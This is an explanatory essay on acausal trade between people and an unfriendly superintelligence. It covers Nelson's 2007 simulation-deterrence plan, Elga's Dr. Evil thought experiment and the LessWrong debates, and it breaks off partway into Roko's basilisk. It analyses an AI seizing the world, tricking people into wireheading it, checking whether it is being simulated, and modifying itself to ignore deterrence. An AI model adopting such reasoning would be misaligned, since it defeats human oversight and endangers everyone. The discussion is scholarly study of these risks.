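# Acausal trade with unfriendly AI: the arguments, the charge that they are too vague, and the replies

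## What acausal trade is and what such an argument must specify

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who have no causal contact. Neither can send the other a message, a payment or a punishment, but each benefits the other because it predicts that the other does the same. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Since 2007, writers concerned with the safety of advanced AI have applied it to a scenario in which a machine far more capable than any human takes control of the world and has no use for the people in it. Some argue that acausal trade would give the machine a reason to spare humanity, and others that the same kind of reasoning would let it threaten humanity. Critics reply that these arguments leave out the assumptions their conclusions depend on.

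In this literature, a superintelligent AI is friendly if its goals match human values and unfriendly if they don't. "Aligned superintelligence" is the newer term for a friendly AI. An unfriendly AI need not be hostile. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no ill will toward people, but it could use the matter in their bodies and their planet to make paperclips.

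An argument that an unfriendly AI would trade with people it has already defeated must explain what the AI would get in return, since those people hold nothing that it could not simply take. We can't expect it to spare them just because doing so would take little of its energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI that has built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. Leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 out of a fortune of $170 billion, a request that Arnault would not grant.

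The arguments about acausal trade therefore involve someone else to reward the AI, someone with power in a place the AI cannot reach. But the AI cannot influence anyone there, at least in the ordinary sense. The arguments therefore require that it can be rational to act for the sake of something that one's act does not cause. Philosophers have debated whether it can for decades, mostly through two puzzles.

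### The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| Defect | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 15 rather than 10 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, but they would have got 10 each if both had cooperated.

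The other player could instead be a copy, with the same mind and information, in a separate room. If copies always choose alike, the only possible payoffs are 10 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating looks better. This can hold even if the copy is imperfect. If *p* is the chance that the two choices match, whichever choice it is, cooperating has an expected payoff of 10*p*, and defecting has *p* + 15(1 − *p*), or 15 − 14*p*. The two are equal when 24*p* = 15, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* exceeds 0.625. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers agents whose decisions match 80% of the time. At that rate, the expected payoffs here are 8 for cooperating and 3.8 for defecting.

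A single probability that the two players' choices match doesn't show whether the other player's choice varies with one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses two probabilities instead: the chance that the other player cooperates if one cooperates, and the chance that he cooperates if one defects. If he cooperates 80% of the time regardless, cooperating yields 8 on average, but defecting yields 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 1 = 12.2. A partner's high rate of cooperation is therefore no reason to cooperate unless his choice varies with one's own.

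Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, replaces the copy with a predictor. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the player would take both. She fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the player chooses. If she is right with probability *p*, taking only the opaque box yields *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both yields $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Taking only the opaque box therefore yields more on average when *p* exceeds 0.5005.

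Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are the same. The best way to predict someone is to build a replica and watch what it does, and a fellow prisoner is a replica, though usually a poor one. Lewis put the threshold for predictive accuracy at (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, so a replica barely better than a coin toss is enough. The higher threshold of 0.625 comes from payoffs under which defecting gains much more relative to what the other's cooperation is worth. Gary Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* used payoffs of 99, 1, 100 and 0, which lower the threshold to about 0.505. The similarity needed for cooperation therefore can't be determined until someone states the payoffs.

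### Three decision theories

All these calculations use the probability of the other party's act given one's own. According to evidential decision theory, this is the right probability to use, and one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. An evidential decision theorist therefore cooperates with a good enough copy and does not take the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem.

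Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best expected result. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the opaque box is already full or empty and nothing done now will change it, and defects against the copy by the same reasoning. Lewis, who held this view, thought that ratting on the other prisoner is rational however alike the two are and however certain they are of deciding alike.

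The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that people who take one box get rich. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. They can grant that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since having that disposition in time would cause the predictor to fill the box, but they still consider the act itself a mistake. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

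Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, challenged the causal view by imagining a perfectly symmetric universe in which every person has a double in the other half. A man who throws a stone does not cause his double's stone to fly, but he can ensure that it does by throwing his own. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as causing for getting a distant bird killed. He also thought it came in degrees. In his view, a computer replica that goes wrong 8% of the time still gives its original a strong reason to cooperate with it.

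Logical decision theory is a family of views about which correlations an agent should take into account when it chooses. An agent that follows such a view chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs and wherever someone predicts it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* says the agent should ask which logical output of the algorithm it is now running yields the best outcome, whereas a causal theorist asks which physical act does. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory came first. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory followed, and functional decision theory was an attempt to state what the two have in common. The difference between the timeless and updateless versions matters for trade between worlds. An updateless agent counts the good that its policy does in other branches, the alternative ways in which history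 might go. A timeless agent ignores that good because, as *Timeless Decision Theory* explains, it updates on what it has observed before it calculates.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017) gives the fullest statement of the functional version. It describes two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display 7336 knows what the other displays, because both compute the same function. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a predictor is related to the agent as one calculator's answer is to the other's, whereas something merely correlated with the agent's choice is like the matching colour.

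In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Refraining from smoking would be evidence that a person lacks the lesion, but it would not reduce their risk of cancer. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the passenger gains nothing by paying, and paying is no longer evidence of a good outcome because the passenger already knows they were rescued. But someone who would refuse to pay for these reasons will probably be left in the desert, because the driver will detect that their promise is false.

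| | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma against a close copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in the city | do not pay | do not pay | pay |

Some evidential theorists dispute their entry for the smoking lesion, because a smoker who already feels the craving learns nothing more from lighting up. The logical column has a deeper problem. To weigh an option it rejects, the agent must imagine its own decision function returning an output that it logically cannot return. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory. Drescher similarly admitted in his talk that he lacked a precise theory of what "would be the case if" and an entirely satisfactory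 treatment of players who are less than perfectly rational, and an argument about what a real AI and real people would do needs both.

### From copies to trading partners

Arguments that extend acausal cooperation from copies to strangers usually start with Drescher. He argued that we have a choice about some things our actions cannot cause, and that this can justify helping others at a net loss to ourselves. He also noticed that the person we help need not be the person we benefit from, as long as our decision to help a stranger mirrors some other stranger's decision to help.

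The standard definition comes from an article on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Joshua Fox did most of the work on the article, which the EA Forum's *Acausal trade* dates to 12 March 2012. The article describes acausal trade as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. Drescher required the players to be identical or at least similar, but Fox does not, and his agents need not even want the same things.

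The gain from trade comes from differences in what the agents want. In Fox's example, one agent values time and the other values space. Suppose each controls one world, which is equally likely to be rich in time or rich in space. The agent that values time gets 10 from a time-rich world and 1 from a space-rich one, and the agent that values space gets the reverse. If each keeps its own world, each expects 5.5. If each hands over its world whenever that world suits the other agent better, each expects 5 from its own world and 5 from the other's, for a total of 10.

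Unlike the time-lover and the space-lover, a copy learns what its counterpart will do by deciding what to do itself. The time-lover has to work out from general considerations that a space-lover probably exists, what it wants, and that it is also reasoning about time-lovers. The post *Acausal trade: Introduction* reduces the situation to a set of rooms. The agent in each room exists with some probability, acts only in its own room, and may sacrifice some of its own utility to raise that of others whom it will never meet and whose values it may not know. Distance also matters, since a copy in the next room will meet its original afterwards and a copy in another universe never will, as another post, *Acausal Trade*, points out.

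Fox addresses the worry that either party could cheat at the last moment. A good enough predictor would foresee that too, so cheating would gain nothing. Fox also requires that the weaker side be able to do something that makes the trade worthwhile for the stronger side, which bears on the earlier question about the victorious AI. One reader called the article insufficiently explained and full of dubious assertions, and critics have since made much the same charge against its applications to AI.

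### Threats and simulations

If two agents can trade without contact, perhaps one can also extort from the other. A threat is a commitment to harm another agent, at some loss to oneself, made only to change that agent's behaviour. It can be told from a trade by comparing how each party fares with how it would have fared if the other had never thought about it. Someone who gives up 2 and receives 5 is 3 better off than if the partner had ignored him. Someone who gives up 3 to avoid a harm of 10 is 3 worse off than if nobody had threatened him, even if giving in was his best option once threatened. The threatener loses by carrying out the harm, so it has no reason to make the commitment unless it expects the victim to give in. An agent that predictably refuses removes that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theorists resist extortion in this way. An agent that refused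 trades on the same principle would only lose the gains from them.

Several arguments about friendly and hostile AI also rely on the simulation argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization becomes able to run detailed simulations of minds like ours, almost no civilization with that ability chooses to run many, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. If one unsimulated history and 999 simulated ones look the same from inside, someone living in one of them should put the chance of being in base reality, the unsimulated world, at one in a thousand. An AI that applies this reasoning to itself may care what the operators of a simulation would do, because they can reward or punish an AI inside their simulation by ordinary causal means. They can influence an AI in base reality only through its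 uncertainty about where it is.

### The six specifications

Newcomb's problem illustrates what happens when an argument leaves a term open. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, showed that the usual statement of the problem is compatible with two different games. In one, the predictor fixes how her prediction depends on the choice, and the player sets only the choice, so taking one box is best. In the other, the player can make the choice independent of the prediction, and the predictor sets only how likely each prediction is, so taking both is best. Each side in the debate has a sound argument about one of these games, but the usual statement does not specify which is being played. Arguing about the predictor's accuracy does not settle this, because the two games are incompatible for almost any error rate.

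Arguments about acausal trade with an AI can leave more terms unspecified. In a simple case, agent A can give up 1 unit of what it values to provide agent B with 5 units of what B values, and B can do the same for A. A thinks there is a 0.5 probability that B exists. It also thinks that B, if it exists, gives with probability 0.8 if A gives and never gives otherwise. A's expected gain from giving is 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 1, so A gives. B must also expect a gain, based on its own estimate of A. A complete argument must specify six things, and changing any one of them can turn A's gain into a loss.

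1. The possible counterparties and their weights, where a weight is how much a possible world or branch counts in the agent's calculation. If B's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, A loses 0.6. The list also has to be complete. Add an agent C, as likely and as reliable as B, that gives A 5 units only if A does *not* give to B, and A's gain of 1 becomes a loss of 1.

2. How each party's act depends on the other's. A thread on LessWrong, *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, has a homely version of the problem, in which someone puts out an apple because a distant stranger, expecting the apple, will make a donation. If the stranger donates on the strength of a general expectation, he donates with or without the apple, so why bother? Likewise, if B gives with probability 0.8 whatever A does, A's giving costs 1 and gains nothing.

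3. What each party values, and with what returns. For a paperclip maximizer returns are linear: the billionth paperclip is worth as much as the first. People who want a habitable planet have diminishing returns, since the first planet matters far more to them than the tenth. If A already has most of what it wants, so that B's 5 units are worth only 2 to it, A loses 0.2. Diminishing returns can also create a bargain, when an agent gives up what it hardly misses in a world where it has plenty and gets its first units in a world where it has nothing.

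4. The terms of exchange. Suppose B expects 3 units of sacrifice from A for its 5. A's expected receipts are still 2, and the deal now costs it 1 on balance. Ordinary traders haggle until they find a price. Agents with no contact must each predict the same price, and many prices would leave both better off.

5. The decision theory each party follows. A causal decision theorist in A's position sees a cost of 1 and no effect on B, and keeps its unit. An evidential decision theorist gives. A logical decision theorist gives if the 0.8 comes from B's modelling A's decision, and refuses if it comes from some shared background cause, as with the lesion. B's theory matters as much as A's: an agent following functional decision theory stops cooperating, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* notes, when it faces a causal decision theorist. Nor can an argument simply assume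 that a causal AI would rewrite itself into a better trader. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that such an agent would change how it handles future dilemmas and keep its old theory for those already under way, and a partner in another universe, whose prediction the rewriting could not affect, gives it no causal reason to change at all.

6. What makes a commitment binding. Acausal traders have no courts and no reputations, and neither can retaliate. At some point one of them may know that its benefit is already secure, or already lost, and that only the bill remains, which is the position of the hitchhiker in the city. If that thought lowers B's chance of paying from 0.8 to 0.3, A loses 0.25 by giving. People often pay anyway, out of honour. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces human promise-keeping to emotions that there is no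 reason to expect in an AI. An argument that relies on an AI's word has to name something else that would still move it when the bill arrives, such as a decision theory that pays in the city, or program code that the other party can predict in enough detail to know that it will pay.

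## Rolf Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI with simulations (2007)

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a way for people to influence an unfriendly AI that had already escaped their control. He posted it to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI and its consequences. Matolcsi (2024) reports knowing of no earlier mention of the idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

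Nelson imagined two futures. In the first, people build a friendly AI in 2040. In the second, they accidentally release an AI whose only goal is to calculate some quantity C to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the internet and is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. People in 2007 can't make either future more likely, but they can publicly promise what they will do if the first one comes about. Once things have settled down, say in 2050, they will have the friendly AI build a copy of the unfriendly AI, with the goals, beliefs and observations the original would have had. They will run the copy until it believes it is about to destroy humanity. If it goes ahead, they will shut it down before it can calculate C. If it instead finds a harmless way to do the calculation, they will let it finish.

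The unfriendly AI of 2040 will have read this promise on the internet, and it cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. If it is the copy, C will be calculated only if it spares people. Nelson hoped this doubt would restrain the original too.

The copy's own act would cause the shutdown, so the plan could work even on an AI that follows causal decision theory. But the AI must take seriously the possibility that it is the copy, and it must care about what happens to it in the simulation.

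### Alice, Bob and the coin

Nelson's blog post *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007) works out one formal model, in which the unfriendly AI is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an intelligent agent. AIXI receives observations and a reward signal. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run the full version. Nelson used AIXI-tl, which limits the programs' length and the time spent on them, and restricted the reward at each step to 0 or 1.

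Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One of them is a genius who will succeed, and the other will build AIXI by mistake, but nobody can find out which in time. Suppose Alice is the genius. She announces that if she gets to build her AI, it will build an AIXI and feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had built it. If this AIXI spares people, it will keep its reward, and otherwise it will get none. Alice and Bob then toss a coin to decide who builds an AI.

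AIXI comes into existence whoever wins, and it makes the same decision either way because its inputs are the same. It can seize everything by tricking people into building robots that hold down its reward button, then jailing or killing the people. Or it can take control and build the robots but leave people reasonable autonomy wherever this poses no substantial risk to itself. Nelson set the reward at 1 for seizing everything in the real world and at 0.999 for sparing people.

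| | Bob won (AIXI is in the real world) | Alice won (AIXI is in a simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Seize everything | 1 | 0 |
| Spare people | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Let *s* be the probability AIXI gives to being in Alice's simulation. Seizing everything has an expected reward of (1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × 0, or 1 − *s*. Sparing people yields 0.999 whether or not AIXI is in the simulation. AIXI therefore spares them if 0.999 > 1 − *s*, that is, if *s* > 0.001.

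AIXI calculates *s* by comparing the lengths of two programs. If the program for "Alice won" is *d* bits longer than the program for "Bob won", the odds that Alice won are 1 to 2^*d*. AIXI complies if the simulation hypothesis is nine bits longer than its rival, which makes *s* 1/513, but not if it is ten bits longer, which makes *s* 1/1,025, just below the threshold of 0.001.

Nelson thought *d* would be small because both programs describe the same world up to the toss, and the result of the toss makes neither of them longer. They differ mainly in how they locate AIXI's inputs and outputs, since one has to pick out the first powerful AI ever to exist and the other the second. But he did not calculate *d*, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A different language could easily change *d* by ten bits. The plan could tolerate a larger *d* if it asked AIXI for less.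 If sparing people required AIXI to give up only the 4.5 parts in ten billion that Yudkowsky calculated for Earth's sunlight, the simulation hypothesis could be about 31 bits longer.

Nelson called many of his postulates unrealistic. He assumed that AIXI quickly works out the laws of its world and predicts people's actions better than they predict one another's. In his scenario, odd laws of physics make every copy of AIXI indestructible, and its builders can leave it reading in a box for as long as they like before they look at its output. Any AI that wanted to give people what they value could easily do so. Alice's AI can also compute what AIXI would have seen in Bob's world, including how that world would have responded to AIXI's actions.

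Alice's AI must also be transparent, meaning that AIXI can predict everything it will do. AIXI-tl assigns zero reward forever to any scenario it can't compute. If it expects Alice's AI to build a successor too complex for it to compute, it ignores the case in which Alice won and acts as though Bob had won. This is a quirk of the design, since with rewards running from −1 to 0 the same AI would seek out whatever it couldn't compute. Nelson came to think the problem was deeper. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he pointed out that AIXI-tl can't act constructively when it knows of computers as powerful as itself. Most good futures would contain such computers, so the one AI he had modelled was a poor candidate for deterrence.

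### Dr. Evil

Nelson's plan resembles a thought experiment that the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2004. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message, and the Force will torture the duplicate if he does not surrender within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies. Elga argued that he should give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and to being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

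Elga's argument for equal credence goes through a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and, whatever the result, make a duplicate of him. Both wake up feeling like Al. Elga makes three claims about what the person waking should believe:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, since he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, since the researchers made the duplicate either way.
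3. It should still be 10% if he learns only that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second and third claims imply that tails-and-Al is as likely as tails-and-duplicate, because swapping one for the other leaves the credence in heads unchanged. Together with the first claim, they imply that heads-and-Al is as likely as heads-and-duplicate. Al should therefore divide his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate.

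The third claim is controversial. To defend it, Elga supposed that the researchers let only one of the two wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. He argued that whoever wakes knows no more about the coin than Al did the night before. In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) replied that this is circular. Someone who starts out 90% confident that he is Al should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50% on waking, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. The credence stays at 10% only if he already thought he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove. They still considered equal credence a reasonable default, and agreed that Dr. Evil should surrender.

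Weatherson (2005) was more critical in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*. He thought Elga had confused uncertainty with risk by assigning a precise probability where Al may have no basis for one. He also imagined a woman with infinitely many duplicates, each with a serial number. If she thinks every number is equally likely to be hers, each gets probability zero, even though she is certain to have one of them. This breaks a standard rule for adding probabilities.

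Neither criticism weakens Nelson's plan much, because the plan doesn't require anything close to equal credence. With his payoffs, an AI that was 99% sure of being the original would still comply. A more serious problem is that Elga's principle doesn't cover Nelson's case. Elga restricted it to duplicates who live in the same possible world. He called the unrestricted version absurd, because it would require you to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as a person with a body. Dr. Evil and his duplicate share a world, but Nelson's original and copy don't, because if Bob wins there is never a friendly AI to build the copy. A fair coin could set the odds in the Alice and Bob story, but an actual AI would have to estimate how likely people had been to succeed in building a friendly AI, and how likely they would then have been to keep the promise.

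Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his own conclusion, because Dr. Evil could protect himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation beforehand, all with his experiences and facing torture if they *did* surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and he with millions, and the fate of the Earth would depend on a "brain race". Nelson had met the same problem that October, in a draft about an AIXI that copies itself. Suppose the AI in Bob's world makes 999 copies with its own experiences and gives them full reward. If it thinks itself equally likely to be any of these thousand AIs or the one in Alice's simulation, its probability of being in the simulation falls to 1 in 1,001, and it can safely seize everything. Nelson withdrew the draft after concluding that AIXI does not reason this way, but he thought an AI using something like evidential decision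 theory might.

In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson guessed that Elga himself would risk the torture. In November 2007 he had written of his own plan that neither he nor his readers would ever accept such reasoning, but he was asking whether an AI might. By 2012 he was less hopeful, and suspected that many other powerful intelligences, perhaps all of them, might ignore simulation arguments for the same reason people do.

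### The promise and how it could fail

Nelson did not think he had found the best promise. His SL4 message already included a second one, which was to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and then act as if people had made it. He developed this into the Open Promise in November 2007. After superintelligence arrived, people would ask an AI to search for promises worth having made and would keep the best one, or owe nothing if the search found none. To qualify, a promise had to require no advance preparation and nothing blatantly unethical, and use at most about 0.00001 of humanity's resources at that time. Committing to it also had to raise humanity's expected utility by at least the same factor. Lowering the chance of extinction from 50% to just under 49.9995% would be enough.

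This leaves the terms of the bargain unspecified and relies on both AIs to arrive at the same ones. The unfriendly AI would have to work out what the friendly AI would choose, even though no friendly AI exists in its world. Nelson later also saw a danger that people bound by a vague promise would fulfil it in whatever trivial way suited them.

In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson listed other ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation. It might reject the idea through faulty reasoning, or because evolution or its programmers had given it the axiom that its world is real. Nelson thought an AI that rejected the idea would be irrational, since AIs in that position would do better on average by admitting the possibility. He could not call an AI irrational if its goals referred only to things outside any simulation, or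 if it had a basic aim of never letting anyone manipulate it by reward or punishment.

Michael Vassar, commenting on the post, added that the AI might find a different kind of simulation more probable, one where friendliness isn't the best policy, or might ignore the plan for a tiny chance at an infinite payoff available only in the real world. Another correspondent, gwern, warned that the AI could deliberately use more and more computing power to see whether its universe would run short. Nelson thought the strategy had a small but not negligible chance of working, and that with so much at stake it might be worth trying.

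His 2012 list gives much more space to the human side. Perhaps there was never a real chance that people would build a friendly AI, or perhaps they would build one but not bother with the simulations, find them too expensive, or fear that a simulated AI would escape. Later ethical rules might forbid creating a mind for such a purpose. Even if people ran the simulations, a promise made in 2007 might not have influenced their decision. Nelson also considered that the friendly AI might run them on its own initiative because its decision theory recommends it, even against the wishes of the people it serves. The promise would then be unnecessary.

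### The LessWrong exchange of 2010

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion of the plan, one reader raised three objections. Nobody can promise to simulate every possible unfriendly AI, because there are too many things an AI might want. Many goals can't be achieved inside a simulation. And simulating reality accurately may take too many resources.

Another reader answered the first objection that people need only simulate a random sample of AIs, drawn from roughly the same distribution as those that might really have arisen. The objector was not persuaded and wrote that an AI might want large Mersenne primes, digits of pi or digits of Euler's constant, and that every mathematician could add a few more such goals. He concluded that any particular AI should think it very unlikely that someone was simulating it.

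But any particular AI was also very unlikely to arise in reality, and the two improbabilities cancel. Suppose there are a million possible unfriendly AIs, all equally likely, and that the good and bad futures are equally likely too. In the good future, people simulate 100 AIs drawn at random. The chance that the AI that wants digits of pi arises for real is 0.5 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 2 million. The chance that someone simulates it is 0.5 × 100/1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. It should therefore think it is a hundred times as likely to be in a simulation as in the real world, and the ratio would be the same with a billion possible AIs. More pessimistic assumptions still give it some reason to comply. If the chance of a good future is 1% and people keep the promise one time in ten, a single simulation gives a probability of about 0.00101, barely over Nelson's threshold, and a hundred simulations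 give about 9%. A biased sample could make the calculation wrong, because an AI with goals that nobody would think of simulating can safely ignore the promise.

The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a paperclip maximizer may not regard simulated paperclips as paperclips. It would then reason that if it is in the real world it should kill everyone and make paperclips, and that if it is in a simulation nothing it does matters. The reader who had proposed sampling conceded this and concluded that the plan could work only on an AI with satiable goals, such as one that wants to complete a finite calculation. Nelson's original example fits this description, because a calculation carried out inside a simulation is a real calculation, and the AI wants nothing more once C is finished.

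People could try to reward a paperclip maximizer with real paperclips, made outside the simulation, but it values paperclips linearly and may require too many. In 2012 Nelson listed the case of an AI that values resources in proportion to its share of the cosmos and would lose at least some minimum amount by making even a small concession. Suppose that sparing people would use up 0.001 of everything in the real world, and that the AI's reward in the other world is 0.00001 of everything, the ceiling in the Open Promise. If *s* is the probability it assigns to being in the simulation, it complies only if 0.00001 × *s* exceeds 0.001 × (1 − *s*), which requires *s* to be more than 99%. AIXI was much easier to deter because its reward is only a signal, which Alice's AI can supply using almost no resources.

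Commenters in the thread also argued about whether an AI should care about its simulated self at all. One said her answer to anyone threatening to torture a simulation of her was "Bring on the torture!", because the real version of her could not be hurt and the simulated one would gladly suffer for the side that mattered. Someone replied that this makes sense for a person with a cause to win in the real world, but not for an AI that only wants C calculated and does not care where. At even odds, the AI in Nelson's model would be as defiant as the first commenter only if it counted simulated rewards at less than about a thousandth of their full value.

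The discussion ended without agreement on how much computing power the simulations would need. One side argued that a simulation can be much coarser than reality, because an AI that has never lived anywhere else doesn't know how much detail to expect. The simulation program could also delete from the AI's memory any realisation that it was being simulated. The objector doubted that anyone could reliably edit the memory of an AI that was redesigning its own memory. He added that a very capable AI might spot small discrepancies, or might establish that its universe does not permit detailed simulations with any plausible amount of resources. Either finding would let it make a confident guess about whether it was in a simulation. Nelson's plan requires that the AI be unable to tell simulation from reality, even though it would be far better than we are at doing so.

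### Could the AI make itself immune?

Another participant thought that the unfriendly AI could defeat the plan by acting first. Before looking at the outside world, it could modify itself so that it cannot understand threats of this kind. Anyone who later simulated it would find that it had already done so, and threatening it would be pointless.

A commenter replied with a calculation. Let Pg be the AI's probability of completing its task if it leaves the Earth alone, Pb its probability if it converts the Earth into hardware, and Pn the probability that it is not in a simulation. If it makes itself immune, it converts the Earth but can succeed only if it is in the real world, so its chance is Pb × Pn. If it stays as it is and complies, its chance is Pg. It should therefore make itself immune only if Pb × Pn > Pg.

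With Nelson's rewards of 1 and 0.999 as Pb and Pg, the AI should modify itself only if Pn is above 0.999, meaning that its probability of being in a simulation is below 0.001. This is the same threshold as in the Alice and Bob model. If the probability of being in a simulation is higher than that, the AI loses by making itself immune (at even odds, its chance of success falls from 0.999 to 0.5). If it is lower, the AI would have ignored the promise anyway. The option of self-modification therefore makes no difference if Pn is fixed.

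The commenter assumed that the AI's prior beliefs fixed Pn, but Pn also depends on what the people running the simulations do about immune AIs. If they simulate only AIs that they have some hope of influencing, an immune AI can be sure that it is in the real world. Pn is then 1, and modifying itself is the better choice, by 1 to 0.999. If they also simulate immune AIs and shut them down, Pn doesn't change and the modification is a mistake. Another reader observed that an AI that foresaw this policy might decide not to modify itself. But the people who would have to carry out the policy, in 2050, are already safe. They would be spending resources on punishing machines that cannot respond, for the sake of a world that is not theirs, and like the hitchhiker in the city, they would be strongly tempted not to follow through.

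Another reply granted that deterrence fails if every AI makes itself ignore all threats and Nelson's simulations count as threats, but asked why anyone should believe either condition holds. The second is doubtful on Nelson's own numbers. If nobody had thought of the plan, AIXI would get 1 if Bob won and would not exist if Alice won, for an average of 0.5 before the toss. Under the plan, it gets 0.999 whoever wins. Judged from before the toss, the plan is a generous offer, and an AI could accept it even if it refused on principle to give in to threats, as many in the later dispute over Roko's basilisk thought a rational agent should. But an AI that knew it was in the real world would see only a demand for 0.001 of its reward.

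## Roko's basilisk: a threat from a future AI (2010)

Nelson wanted people to influence an AI that did not yet exist. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described the reverse, an AI that influences people before it exists through what they expect it to do to them later. He had a friendly AI in mind, and he offered the argument as a reason not to build it.

Yudkowsky had proposed that a friendly AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Roko believed he had found a flaw in this proposal. He published his post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", on 23 July, and RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* reproduces its central passage. The "burden" was that of donors who considered friendly-AI research the most important cause in the world and wanted to give it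 everything they could without feeling guilty about neglecting their loved ones. The trick relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which everything that could happen does happen in some branch of history, so anyone who gambles gets rich in some branch. Roko combined this with acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches, an idea that later writers developed at much greater length. The post is mostly remembered for its warning about punishment.

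### The argument

LessWrong's wiki article on the basilisk explains the reasoning with two agents, also called Alice and Bob but unrelated to Nelson's pair. Alice lives now and Bob will live later. Alice has an exact copy of Bob's source code, so she can tell that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Suppose that giving the money lowers Alice's payoff by 3 and raises Bob's by 5, and that punishment lowers Alice's by 10 and Bob's by 1. Alice's payoff comes first.

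| | Bob punishes refusal | Bob never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives | −3, 5 | −3, 5 |
| Alice refuses | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Alice sees that Bob punishes refusal, she does better to give, losing 3 rather than 10. If she sees that he never punishes, she keeps her money. Bob therefore seems to gain 5 by being the kind of agent that punishes. But Alice has already chosen by the time Bob exists. If he follows causal decision theory, he will treat her choice as settled and won't punish her, because doing so would only leave him worse off. Alice can see this in his code and ignore him. If he follows a logical decision theory, he will regard Alice's model of him as another instance of his decision procedure, so he can treat her gift as depending on his policy.

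In Roko's argument the friendly AI is Bob and the donors are Alice. It needs roughly these premises:

1. People will eventually build an AI that pursues coherent extrapolated volition, and it will prefer to have existed sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
2. The AI follows a logical decision theory, so it can see a reason to punish donors for decisions they made long ago.
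3. Some donors can predict its policy well enough for their giving to depend on it. Roko thought these would be the people who had considered this very argument, since they had the best chance of simulating the AI's code.
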